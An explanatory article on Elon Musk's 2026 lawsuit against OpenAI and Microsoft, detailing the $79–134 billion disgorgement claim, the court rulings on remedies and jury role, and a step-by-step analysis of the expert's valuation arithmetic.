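# Musk's $79–134 billion claim against OpenAI and Microsoft and how it was calculated

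## The lawsuit, Musk's $38 million and OpenAI's corporate structure

On 16 January 2026 Elon Musk asked a federal court in Oakland, California, to order OpenAI and Microsoft to pay him between $79 billion and $134 billion. Musk helped found OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as a charity in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He argued that its leaders had since turned the charity into a business, with Microsoft's money and help, and that he was entitled to the "wrongful gains" both companies had made from his early support. In April 2026 he asked that any money go to OpenAI's nonprofit instead of to him. On 18 May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the court dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

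Musk sought disgorgement, an order to give up gains made through a wrong. Courts measure it by the defendant's gain, not the claimant's loss, so a gift of $38 million could lead to a demand roughly 2,100 to 3,500 times as large. In a filing called a notice of remedies, he sought $65.50 billion to $109.43 billion from OpenAI and $13.30 billion to $25.06 billion from Microsoft, according to a legal blog's summary, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026). The figures came from C. Paul Wazzan, a financial economist and Musk's expert witness. Musk also asked for punitive damages and an injunction, without specifying either, and he named no sum for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, or Greg Brockman, its president, though he had sued both men. By one estimate that the blog cited, OpenAI had $17.5 billion in cash and securities, so even the low end of the claim against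 it was more than three times its reserves.

### The parties and the accusation

The case, *Musk v. Altman*, went before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Musk had first sued in a California state court in February 2024, but he withdrew that suit in June, a day before a hearing on the defendants' request to dismiss it. He filed the federal suit against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in August 2024. In November, he added two plaintiffs, the AI company xAI, which he had started in 2023, and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member. He also added Microsoft as a defendant, along with Reid Hoffman and Deannah Templeton, who both had links to Microsoft and OpenAI, and California's attorney general, whom he had tried to bring in on his own side.

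Gonzalez Rogers summarized Musk's accusation in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Musk alleges that Altman and Brockman pretended to share his worries about AI and solicited millions from him by promising an organization that would put people before profit and counterbalance the big companies in the field. He says they knew he was giving on condition that they use the money charitably, but then built a for-profit business with a network of companies in which Altman and Microsoft held large stakes.

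OpenAI denied all of it. *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which OpenAI published on the day of Musk's notice, says that Musk agreed in 2017 that a for-profit structure would come next, that talks broke down because the other founders would not give him full control, and that he left after putting their chance of success at zero. OpenAI also called the suit part of a harassment campaign meant to slow it down and help xAI, a direct competitor that Musk owns. In 2025, OpenAI had rejected Musk's unsolicited $97.4 billion bid for the assets of the nonprofit that controls it.

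Musk answered the charge of hypocrisy by telling the jury that he objected to turning a nonprofit into a for-profit, not to for-profit AI companies as such. Under cross-examination, he conceded that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and that xAI carries that risk too, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). His ownership of xAI is relevant to why he sued and how far a jury might believe him, but it does not settle whether OpenAI misused a gift.

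### What Musk gave

When OpenAI started in December 2015, it announced that its donors had committed $1 billion. According to emails that OpenAI (2024) published after Musk first sued, Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk proposed the larger figure, telling them that $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what others were spending and that he would cover whatever nobody else provided. Donations fell far short of the pledge. OpenAI's motion for summary judgment (2025) put all charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million.

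Musk donated money to OpenAI in quarterly installments and paid the rent on an office building for it. His last quarterly gift, of $5 million, came in May 2017, and he stopped paying the rent in 2020, according to TechYes' *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026). In 2023 he wrote on X that he had donated $100 million. On the witness stand, after the judge told him to answer the question, he gave the figure his lawsuit relies on: "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million."

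Some earlier accounts put Musk's contributions at about $45 million. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it had raised "less than $45M" from Musk, which is consistent with $38 million. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk's own lawyer had put the total at about $45 million up to 2018, which is harder to reconcile with the later figure. The lawyer may have counted the rent or other support as well as the cash, but this is a guess, since neither OpenAI's post nor Musk's answer in court broke the total down. The gap makes little difference to the claim, because Musk measured it by OpenAI's gains.

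Engadget's *Elon Musk is looking for a $134 billion payout* quotes Musk's notice, which called the $38 million "roughly 60 percent of the nonprofit's seed funding". The same amount is about 29 percent of OpenAI's total funding from 2016 to 2020. Both figures can be right, because 60 percent implies a total of about $63 million, and Musk's side appears to be counting only the first years, when he gave heavily and others gave little. Brockman's private notes from November 2017 fit that reading, since they record Musk complaining that he "didn't expect to be 70% of the cash contributions". Whether the early years are the right base is a matter of judgment, and the choice affects how much of OpenAI's present value an expert would attribute to Musk.

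OpenAI's lawyers stressed that Musk had made no cash gift to OpenAI itself. He gave to two donor-advised funds and to YC, and they passed the money on to OpenAI. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account whose sponsor legally owns the money and can choose whether to follow the donor's advice. YC was acting as OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, which meant it could accept tax-deductible gifts for a project that had no tax exemption of its own.

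Musk also claimed credit for nonfinancial contributions. In the notice he listed recruiting key employees, introducing the founders to business contacts and advising them on how to run a startup. In court he added his reputation, his ideas and the name OpenAI. "Without me, it would not exist," he said. Wazzan's estimate depends on such contributions as well as the cash.

### How Musk left

By 2017 the founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing power, far more than donors would give, so they began to discuss forming a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive, and he withheld funding while they argued, so Hoffman had to cover salaries. Musk testified that his majority was meant to shrink quickly as new investors came in. Under the plan he would have filled four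 of the twelve board seats, and Altman, Brockman and the scientist Ilya Sutskever one each.

On 20 September 2017, Musk ended the discussion by email. He told the others to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit" and said he would not fund them further without a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for their startup. A court ruling published by FindLaw quotes the email.

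The surviving notes contain support for both sides. In a call that same month, Musk himself had talked about how to "transition from non-profit" to some kind of corporation that would remain essentially philanthropic, and he said the nonprofit should continue "in some form". This counts against his claim that he gave on condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit. But in November Brockman wrote that if they went for-profit without Musk, "his story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". OpenAI replies that Brockman and Sutskever never accepted Musk's terms and so never broke a promise to him.

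Musk left the board on 21 February 2018. OpenAI cited Tesla's growing work on AI and said he would keep donating and advising. A year later, Altman sent him a draft press release about the new for-profit, and Musk asked him to "be explicit" that Musk had no financial interest in it. Because Musk was a donor and not a shareholder, he could not ask for a return on an investment and had to show that OpenAI had misused his gift.

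### The for-profit and its owners

OpenAI set up its for-profit in 2019 as a subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. Investors could earn up to 100 times their original holding, and any profit above that would have gone to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

Microsoft invested $1 billion almost immediately, in July 2019. By October 2025 it had invested more than $13 billion in total, according to The American Bazaar. It also supplied computing services and held exclusive rights to much of OpenAI's technology.

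On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with a simpler one in a recapitalization. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must by law pursue a stated mission as well as consider its shareholders. The profit limits disappeared, and every owner now held ordinary shares. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, announced the change in *Built to benefit everyone* and wrote that it followed nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the charity.

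The stakes below come from OpenAI's *Our structure* and, for Microsoft, a Microsoft statement (2025). The dollar values assume the for-profit was worth $500 billion, its valuation at the time. The value in the last row is that row's share of the $500 billion.

| Owner of the OpenAI for-profit | Share, October 2025 | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI nonprofit (OpenAI Foundation) | 26% | $130 billion |
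| Microsoft | roughly 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

Microsoft's share was 32.5 percent excluding OpenAI's most recent funding rounds, which diluted the stakes of earlier investors. The nonprofit also holds a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

The nonprofit's power comes from its sole right to appoint the for-profit's directors and replace them at any time, not from its 26 percent stake. OpenAI cites this right as proof that the charity remains in charge, and says the stake, worth $130 billion, has made it one of the richest charities in the world. Musk treated the same $130 billion as a measure of what his gifts had helped to produce. The recapitalization made his calculation much easier, because ordinary shares in a company with a known valuation have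 an obvious price, unlike a right to any profit above a cap.

### From 26 claims to a trial

Musk and his fellow plaintiffs began with 26 claims. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring during the case, but she offered an early trial on the core claims and proposed to put the others on hold. Over the following months she dismissed many of the 26 outright, including breach of an express contract, false advertising, racketeering and three claims Musk had brought on behalf of the nonprofit. Five claims against OpenAI proceeded to the exchange of evidence. Musk dropped one of these, for breach of an implied contract, in October 2025.

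That left four claims against OpenAI. Breach of charitable trust means using assets given to a charity for purposes other than those the donor gave them for. To prove fraud, Musk had to show that the founders had deceived him and that he had relied on what they told him. Constructive fraud covers a similar deception by someone who owes the victim a special duty of loyalty. Unjust enrichment means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. The nonprofit Musk had once funded was a defendant to all four claims, as OpenAI (2026) pointed out in a later filing.

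OpenAI asked the judge for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on all four claims. A court grants this only if there is no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. On 15 January 2026, the day before Musk filed his notice, Gonzalez Rogers denied the request on every claim, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). She kept Microsoft in the case on one claim, that it had aided and abetted the breach of charitable trust.

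OpenAI's main argument against the trust claim was that Musk had no legal interest left to defend because he had given the money through a donor-advised fund. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and in exchange gives up control of the money. OpenAI's lawyers relied on a 2022 appeal ruling, *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, in which a donor could not sue such a fund for mismanaging his contributions. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, writing that barring Musk because he had used an intermediary would leave a great many charitable trusts with far less enforcement, "contrary to the modern trend" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, 2026).

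The judge did not find that a trust existed. She had called that question "a toss-up" in March 2025, and in January she still described the evidence as unclear. Musk said he had given on the condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit, and a jury would have to decide whether he had set those terms. On fraud, she pointed to a conflict in the record. In September 2017 Zilis told Musk by email that Brockman wanted to continue with the nonprofit structure, and two months later Brockman wrote privately that if they became a for-profit within three months "then it was a lie". A jury could read the two documents as evidence of deception or of Brockman changing his mind.

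OpenAI had also argued that the fraud and unjust enrichment claims were filed too late, under time limits of two or three years. The court denied summary judgment, so OpenAI could still raise that defense at trial, where the case was decided on timing.

Musk narrowed the case again on 24 April 2026, three days before jury selection, when the judge allowed him to drop both fraud claims, according to Mealey's *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial* (2026). He went to trial against OpenAI only on breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

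## Choosing a remedy based on the defendants' gains

A plaintiff who proves he was wronged can usually seek money based on either what he lost or what the defendant gained. When Musk sued in August 2024, he sought compensatory damages for his losses, as well as restitution, disgorgement of the defendants' gains and a constructive trust, which would have required the defendants to hold any assets traceable to his gifts for his benefit, according to HackerNoon's *Musk Wants It All* (2024). Seventeen months later, in the notice of remedies, he put a number only on disgorgement.

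If a court had ordered OpenAI to return Musk's $38 million with interest at 7 percent a year, compounded for ten years, he would have received about $75 million, far less than the $79–134 billion he claimed. Even the $75 million is slightly high, since he made the gifts over several years and not all at the start.

| Way of measuring Musk's claim against OpenAI | Amount | Multiple of his gifts |
|---|---|---|
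| Return of the gifts | $38 million | 1 |
| Return of the gifts with ten years' interest at 7% | about $75 million | 2 |
| Disgorgement, low estimate | $65.50 billion | about 1,700 |
| Disgorgement, high estimate | $109.43 billion | about 2,900 |

The choice of remedy did far more to make the number large than Wazzan's method, which drew most of the criticism. Wazzan multiplied the value of the OpenAI for-profit by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the 50 to 75 percent that he credited to Musk. If he had credited Musk with only 1 percent, the result would still have been about $1.3 billion, or 17 times the gifts with interest. OpenAI argued that any recovery should be limited to the face value of the donations, according to *Looking Past Valuation Headlines*, an analysis by the legal technology company Darrow.

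### The rule on wrongful gains

American courts often take their rule on disgorgement from the *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment*, a summary of the law published in 2011 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. A restatement binds nobody until a court adopts it. Under section 51(4), people who knowingly do wrong must give up "the net profit attributable to the underlying wrong", as must fiduciaries, such as trustees, who break their duty to put someone else's interests first. A comment to the section defines that profit as the "net increase in the assets of the wrongdoer", to the extent that the increase is attributable to the wrong. Gonzalez Rogers quoted both passages in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

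Suppose a trustee takes $10,000 from a trust and buys shares that rise to $1 million. The trust has lost only $10,000 and some interest, but the trustee owes the full $1 million, because otherwise he would profit by $990,000 from breaching his duty. If he had bought the shares with $10,000 of the trust's money and $90,000 of his own, a court would normally attribute only a tenth of the profit to the breach.

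OpenAI is much closer to the mixed case. Its value came from gifts by Musk and others, more than $13 billion from Microsoft, and years of work by its staff. Disgorgement covers only the gains that a court can attribute to the wrongdoing, so Musk needed both a large gain and a convincing reason to attribute much of it to what the defendants had done with his contributions.

Gonzalez Rogers relied on a California precedent, the 2014 appeal ruling in *American Master Lease v. Idanta Partners*. The defendants in that case had aided a company's founders in violating their fiduciary duties to the plaintiff, and had bought stock in the company. The appeal court held that they were liable to give up their profit on the stock, measured by the increase in their assets and not by any matching loss to the plaintiff. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of federal securities law in *Sripetch v. SEC*.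 The Securities and Exchange Commission wanted more than $4.1 million from a man who objected that it had no evidence of losses to investors, and the justices held that it did not need any. That ruling interprets a federal statute and does not govern a claim under California law, but it shows that Musk did not go beyond the remedy's usual scope by asking for more than he had lost.

The burden of proof also helped Musk on the amount. Under section 51(5), the claimant must produce evidence for a reasonable approximation of the wrongful gain, and the defendant then bears the risk of any remaining uncertainty. The rule is meant to stop a wrongdoer from benefiting by mixing the money so thoroughly that nobody can separate it. Musk still had to prove the wrong and that it led to the gain. Gonzalez Rogers noted that evidence of causation often comes from fact witnesses, and that an expert may assume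 their evidence will succeed and calculate the gain. Wazzan assumed that the defendants were liable and calculated their gains.

Whether OpenAI had gained anything yet was a harder question, because Wazzan's estimate rested on the value of shares that the nonprofit still owned. The restatement's definition favors Musk, because a person's assets increase when his shares rise in value, whether or not he sells them. *American Master Lease* also concerned the profit on a holding of stock. And by letting Wazzan present his figures, Gonzalez Rogers at least allowed jurors to hear a claim based on unsold shares.

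Still, an unrealized gain is awkward to take away because its value keeps changing. The for-profit was worth $500 billion in October 2025. Six months later, Musk testified that it was an $800 billion company. At that valuation, a 26 percent stake would be worth $208 billion instead of $130 billion, before any dilution by new investors, though the alleged wrong had not changed. A fall in the price would shrink the claim just as arbitrarily. A court could avoid some of this by ordering OpenAI to hand over shares instead of cash, and Wazzan seems to have had that in mind. Asked at his deposition whether the nonprofit would be paying back wrongful gains, he said that "some portion of their economic interests would transfer to Musk". Transferring shares would also address the objection that OpenAI did not have $65.5 billion in the bank.

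### What Musk asked for on each claim

Musk filed the notice on the judge's instructions, after the exchange of evidence had closed. Its stated purpose was to set out "the principal remedies he seeks on each of his claims". At a pretrial hearing on 13 March 2026, Gonzalez Rogers asked Musk's counsel whether the remedy was identical on all four claims against OpenAI, and counsel answered "Correct, Your Honor", according to the transcript OpenAI quoted in an April filing. Musk therefore wanted the same sum from OpenAI whether he won on fraud, constructive fraud, breach of charitable trust or unjust enrichment, and winning all four would not have multiplied it. The separate sum from Microsoft depended on his one claim against that company.

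The single remedy best fits breach of charitable trust and constructive fraud, because both involve the kind of special duty for which courts developed disgorgement. For ordinary fraud, Darrow expected a court to award the donation, interest and perhaps any specific benefits directly traceable to it. That may be too narrow, because section 51 covers anyone who knowingly does wrong, which clearly includes a person who commits fraud. A person can be unjustly enriched without having done anything wrong, and innocent recipients face lighter liability under the restatement. To recover the full profit on an unjust enrichment claim alone, Musk would therefore probably also have had to show knowing misconduct or a breach of duty.

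Wazzan did not calculate any figures for Altman and Brockman. When OpenAI's lawyers asked him how much of the wrongful gain he had found was a gain by the OpenAI nonprofit, he answered "All of it", and he agreed that he had not analyzed the profits of any other OpenAI defendant. OpenAI used this to argue that the jury's verdict form should not include the two men, since nobody had proposed a way to work out what they owed.

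Musk also wrote in the notice that if the jury found a defendant liable, he would ask the judge after the trial for remedies without a dollar figure, which he described as "appropriate equitable relief", including an injunction. OpenAI promptly asked him what other remedies he wanted. According to OpenAI, he refused to say, promised to include the details in his proposed jury instructions, and then left them out. He specified the injunctions only in April, in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (Musk, 2026), where he also gave up any payment to himself.

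### Donor or investor

In the notice, Musk explained the size of his demand by comparing himself to a startup investor, who may see gains "many orders of magnitude greater than the investor's initial investment", according to Claims Journal's *Musk Seeks up to $134 Billion From OpenAI And Microsoft*.

OpenAI and Microsoft replied that Musk's gifts gave him no stake. In OpenAI's *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026), they accused Wazzan of estimating an economic interest that Musk "does not have, but would like to have". They called it legally incoherent to turn charitable gifts into a stake of more than $100 billion and then raid the nonprofit's assets to pay him for it.

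Some of the best evidence that Musk did not give to OpenAI as an investor came from his own side. Briefly's *Elon Musk accused of making up math to squeeze $134B from OpenAI* reports that Wazzan, under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, admitted he had no reason to think Musk had hoped to profit from his gifts. In 2019, Musk had asked Altman to make clear in public that Musk had no financial interest in the new for-profit. Legum's *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk told the jury he had given OpenAI "$38 million of essentially free funding". The phrase helped show how much OpenAI had benefited, but it also suggests that Musk did not regard the money as an investment.

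Even if one accepts the comparison, the claimed return is high. To turn $38 million into $65.5 billion in ten years, an investment would have to more than double in value every year. Some early stakes in technology companies have done that well. But the first investors in OpenAI's for-profit, in 2019, agreed to a limit of 100 times their money, which would be $3.8 billion on a $38 million investment. Musk could fairly reply that he gave earlier and took a bigger risk, but he was claiming at least 17 times as much as those investors' original terms would have allowed on the same sum.

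The comparison also has a deeper conflict with Musk's main claim, which was that OpenAI had misused money he gave to a charity. That claim required him to be a donor, but he was explaining the amount by describing himself as something like a shareholder. If he had bought shares, there would have been no charitable gift to misuse, and he would have had whatever rights his shares gave him.

Musk argued that disgorgement does not depend on what the claimant owned. In the parties' joint pretrial statement, which OpenAI later quoted, he described his claim as one for money to pay for "some benefit the defendant had received from him". He added that ordinary damages would not make up for the distinct harm of having his charitable contributions used without authorization. On this view, the comparison to an investor only illustrated how a small sum can grow, and his right to the money came from the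 defendants' conduct.

The law can require a defendant to give up gains that the claimant never owned. An employee who takes a bribe normally has to hand it to his employer, although the employer never owned the bribe and could not lawfully have earned it. If claimants had to prove that the profit would otherwise have been theirs, they could rarely obtain disgorgement, and the remedy would do little to discourage disloyalty. In Pretrial Order No. 2, Gonzalez Rogers found Wazzan's approach "consistent with the disgorgement remedy that Musk seeks". She was deciding what evidence to allow, not whether Musk should be paid, but she did not exclude the theory because of OpenAI's point about ownership.

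OpenAI's argument is stronger on the amount. If Musk's right did not depend on owning shares, it is hard to see why his portion of the gain should. Yet two of the four factors Wazzan considered in reaching 50 to 75 percent were the stake Musk proposed for himself in 2017, in a deal that never happened, and his stake in xAI. An investor has a definite percentage because he negotiated it in exchange for a definite sum at a definite price, which Musk never did. The investor comparison was supposed to be only an illustration, but Wazzan used it to help set the percentage.

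OpenAI also had a good point about who had gained. Musk alleged that insiders and investors had enriched themselves at a charity's expense, but Wazzan's figure for OpenAI measured the charity's own wealth, and under the original notice the charity would have paid Musk. OpenAI and Microsoft called such a transfer from a nonprofit to a donor turned competitor "implausible". A bribed employee's profit goes to the employer he betrayed, and in a breach of charitable trust the closest match to that employer is the charitable purpose, not a donor. Musk later decided that any money should go to the nonprofit, which removed much of this difficulty but also meant giving up the remedy his expert had been hired to calculate.

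### A question for the judge or the jury

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in federal court for the kinds of claims that English courts of law used to hear. Those courts used juries and awarded damages, while courts of equity enforced trusts and issued injunctions without juries. Disgorgement is difficult to classify because it ends in a payment of money, like damages, but much of it grew out of the law of trusts.

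Musk wanted the remedy classified as legal, which would have given a jury the right to set the amount and allowed him to ask for punitive damages. He argued in the pretrial statement that the classification depended on whether he was seeking a particular piece of property or only a sum of money, and that he was seeking the latter. Wazzan's testimony about economic interests transferring to Musk did not help this argument, because a share of a particular company is a particular piece of property.

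Federal courts generally refuse equitable remedies when ordinary damages would be adequate, so Musk also argued in the same document that damages would not be adequate in his case. Lawyers often make alternative arguments like these. But he said he needed a remedy beyond damages because the defendants had misused charitable contributions, and that reason made his claim look more like one about a trust.

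In a footnote to their February brief, OpenAI and Microsoft wrote that Musk was assuming a right to have jurors decide disgorgement, that the sides were still discussing this, and that the two companies reserved their rights. At the March hearing, Gonzalez Rogers said that the jury's finding on money would probably be advisory and that she would set the amount herself after the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial*.

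She also doubted that punitive damages would be available. Courts award these in addition to compensation, to punish especially bad conduct. In the notice, Musk had reserved the right to seek them on his claims of intentional wrongdoing. Punitive damages equal to the disgorgement he wanted would have doubled his claim to between $158 billion and $269 billion. Local News Matters, reporting on the hearing, said that losing punitive damages can be a severe blow to a plaintiff but seemed to matter less to Musk, who might collect $134 billion without them.

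At first the judge left open the possibility of punitive damages. In her first pretrial order she wrote that they were unlikely but told the lawyers to have witnesses on the defendants' finances available at 30 minutes' notice once the jury began deliberating, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman prepares for April 27 trial date* (2026). A jury setting punitive damages would normally hear how much the company can afford to pay.

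On 31 March the judge ruled that Musk's claim was equitable, not legal, and that he could not seek punitive damages, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk can't seek punitive damages in OpenAI fraud case, judge rules* (2026). The two conclusions go together because California courts generally allow punitive damages only alongside legal damages. The result also fits the purpose of disgorgement under section 51, which is to remove the profit from a wrong while avoiding a penalty as far as possible. Musk had chosen the remedy that produced the largest figure, and that choice prevented him from seeking punitive damages as well.

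The ruling left the claim at $79–134 billion but moved the decision to the judge, who might view the figure differently. Jurors had to deal with a famous plaintiff, a famous defendant and an expert's range of figures, whereas a judge must give reasons for her findings and has wide discretion over equitable remedies. She could have accepted Wazzan's starting point and then credited Musk with a far smaller share.

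The jury's role soon shrank further. On 16 April Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to the judge's proposal to separate liability from remedies, with an advisory jury for liability (Berg, *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury*, 2026). Gonzalez Rogers ordered the split the next day, though she had earlier indicated that she would not (Daily Journal, *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*, 2026). Courts rarely use advisory juries. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law that a jury can add legitimacy to an outcome but that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026). The jurors would advise on whether OpenAI and Microsoft had done anything wrong, and Gonzalez Rogers would consider what the companies owed only if she then found them liable.

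## Putting a value on the nonprofit's stake

Musk relied on one expert, C. Paul Wazzan, to calculate what OpenAI and Microsoft owed, according to Bloomberg Law. Wazzan specializes in valuations and damages for commercial lawsuits. His biography lists nearly 100 depositions and more than a dozen trial appearances, according to *Musk wants up to $134B in OpenAI lawsuit, despite $700B fortune*. He has also invested seed money in technology startups through his own venture capital firm, and Gonzalez Rogers cited that experience in Pretrial Order No. 2 when she allowed his testimony. OpenAI and Microsoft disputed his method but not his qualifications. He wrote two reports for the case, and the companies deposed him for a full day.

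### The three steps

Wazzan started with the current value of the OpenAI for-profit. He multiplied it by the nonprofit's share of the company, then by the part of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk, as OpenAI summarized the method from Musk's notice:

*wrongful gains = value of the for-profit × nonprofit's share × attribution share*

The attribution share ran from 50 to 75 percent, which Wazzan justified by Musk's early money and help, among other things. The first two steps only establish what the nonprofit's stake was worth and don't depend on Musk's role.

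For the value of the for-profit, Wazzan used $500 billion, OpenAI's valuation in the fall of 2025, according to Drew, in *What OpenAI Could Owe Elon Musk; An xAI Hiring Spree*. For the nonprofit's share he used 26.2 percent, a more exact version of the 26 percent that OpenAI had announced. The low end of the claim against OpenAI follows directly:

- $500 billion × 26.2% = $131 billion
- $131 billion × 50% = $65.5 billion

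The value of the stake is almost the same as the $130 billion that Taylor gave when he announced the recapitalization.

### A larger stake at the high end

Raising Wazzan's attribution share from 50 to 75 percent does not fully account for the high end. That change alone would give $98.25 billion, which is $11.18 billion less than the $109.43 billion claimed in the notice.

| | Low end | High end |
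|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's stake (26.2% of $500 billion) | $131 billion | $131 billion |
| Attribution share | 50% | 75% |
| Result of the formula | $65.5 billion | $98.25 billion |
| Amount in the notice | $65.50 billion | $109.43 billion |
| Stake that the notice's amount implies | $131 billion | $145.9 billion |

A second input must therefore have changed along with the attribution share. Neither Gonzalez Rogers's order nor the companies' reply brief explains the change, so the $145.9 billion figure is inferred from the arithmetic. Wazzan could have reached it with a for-profit worth about $557 billion or a nonprofit share of about 29.2 percent.

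He may also have counted the nonprofit's warrant, which has value even before the share price rises enough to trigger it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the nonprofit later valued its equity at about $140.2 billion as of the end of 2025, and its rights to further shares at another $26.8 billion. 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026) says the figures come from a tax filing that the New York Times obtained. A warrant worth $14.9 billion would close Wazzan's gap, and the nonprofit's own figure for its rights is nearly twice that. The explanation is therefore plausible, but no document connects the warrant to his high estimate.

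If only the attribution share changed, the top of each range would be 1.5 times the bottom. The top is actually 1.67 times the bottom for OpenAI and 1.88 times for Microsoft. Because these ratios differ, a larger nonprofit stake cannot explain both on its own.

The published total is the sum of the two ranges. At the low end, $65.50 billion from OpenAI and $13.30 billion from Microsoft make $78.80 billion. At the high end, $109.43 billion and $25.06 billion make $134.49 billion. News reports rounded these to $79 billion and $134 billion. The sum treats the two amounts as separate debts, which the defendants called double counting.

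### Which date to use

OpenAI's value rose so quickly that the choice of valuation date could double the claim or cut it by more than half. A funding round in October 2024, two months after Musk sued, valued the company at $157 billion, and by February 2025 it was in talks for another at up to $300 billion, according to Nolan (2025). If the nonprofit had owned 26.2 percent, the formula would have produced $20.6–30.9 billion at the $157 billion valuation and $39.3–59.0 billion at $300 billion.

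A late valuation date suits disgorgement better, because a court that wants to leave a wrongdoer with no profit has to consider what the shares are worth at judgment. But by then much may have happened that had nothing to do with the wrong. David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, said at his deposition that he was concerned with earlier restructurings, not the 2025 transaction itself. Wazzan nevertheless measured the wrongful gain using a stake whose size that transaction had set.

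His valuation was also out of date by the trial. On 1 April 2026, less than four weeks before jury selection, OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). In November it reportedly raised more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The reported amount was $11 billion in Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) and $15 billion in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), which relayed CNBC's reporting.

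When a company sells new shares, existing shareholders who buy none end up with a smaller percentage, so it would be wrong simply to multiply these valuations by 26.2 percent. The $852 billion includes $122 billion of new money, so the company was worth $730 billion without it. The new investors received about 14.3 percent of the shares, which would have reduced the nonprofit's stake from 26.2 to about 22.4 percent. That smaller share of $852 billion is worth $191 billion, the same as 26.2 percent of $730 billion. The new money therefore did not raise the value of the nonprofit's holding, which had grown from $131 billion because investors were willing to pay more for the existing business.

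The table applies Wazzan's 50 to 75 percent to each valuation, first with the nonprofit's stake fixed and then with it diluted. It covers only the claim against OpenAI and leaves out the unexplained increase at the high end.

| Value of the for-profit | Claim with a fixed 26.2% stake | Stake after dilution | Claim after dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion (October 2025) | $65.5–98.3 billion | 26.2% | $65.5–98.3 billion |
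| $730 billion (2026 round, without the new money) | $95.6–143.4 billion | 26.2% | $95.6–143.4 billion |
| $852 billion (April 2026) | $111.6–167.4 billion | 22.4% | $95.6–143.4 billion |
| $1.25 trillion (November 2026) | $163.8–245.6 billion | 22.2% | $138.6–207.9 billion |

The diluted figures assume that OpenAI issued no shares outside these two rounds, that the nonprofit neither bought nor sold any, and that the $1.25 trillion includes $15 billion of new money. Shares granted to employees would reduce the nonprofit's percentage further.

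Even with dilution, the low end more than doubles in 13 months, although Musk contributed nothing during that time. Musk owned no shares, so he would be relying on the comparison with an investor if he answered that shareholders also benefit from growth that others bring about.

### What a private valuation measures

OpenAI has no stock market price. Instead, a few investors negotiate a price for a small part of the company, and that price is used to value the whole. The $500 billion figure came from a private share deal that Fortune (2025) reported on 2 October 2025. Investors settled on the price almost four weeks before the nonprofit received its 26 percent, while OpenAI was still negotiating with Microsoft over its new structure.

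In September 2026, investors were offering to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). That difference would change the value of a 22.4 percent nonprofit stake by about $67 billion, slightly more than the low end of Musk's claim against OpenAI. A stock market listing would have provided a more objective price, but Altman had said that OpenAI would not go public that year, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round*.

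The amount raised in a private round can also be uncertain. Of the $50 billion that Amazon agreed to invest in the round completed in April 2026, $35 billion depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. This matters little if the calculation allows for dilution, because the value of the nonprofit's holding then does not depend on how much new money arrives. If the percentage is fixed, however, the holding's calculated value includes 26.2 percent of all the new money, or about $32 billion, some of which Amazon may never pay.

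Appraisers usually discount shares that the owner cannot easily sell. Wazzan apparently did not, since his inputs multiply to exactly $65.5 billion without one. A 20 percent discount, chosen only for illustration, would have lowered that to $52.4 billion. He also apparently added nothing for control, although the nonprofit appoints the for-profit's directors and a buyer would normally pay extra for that power. It is hard to say which adjustment would be larger for a company like OpenAI.

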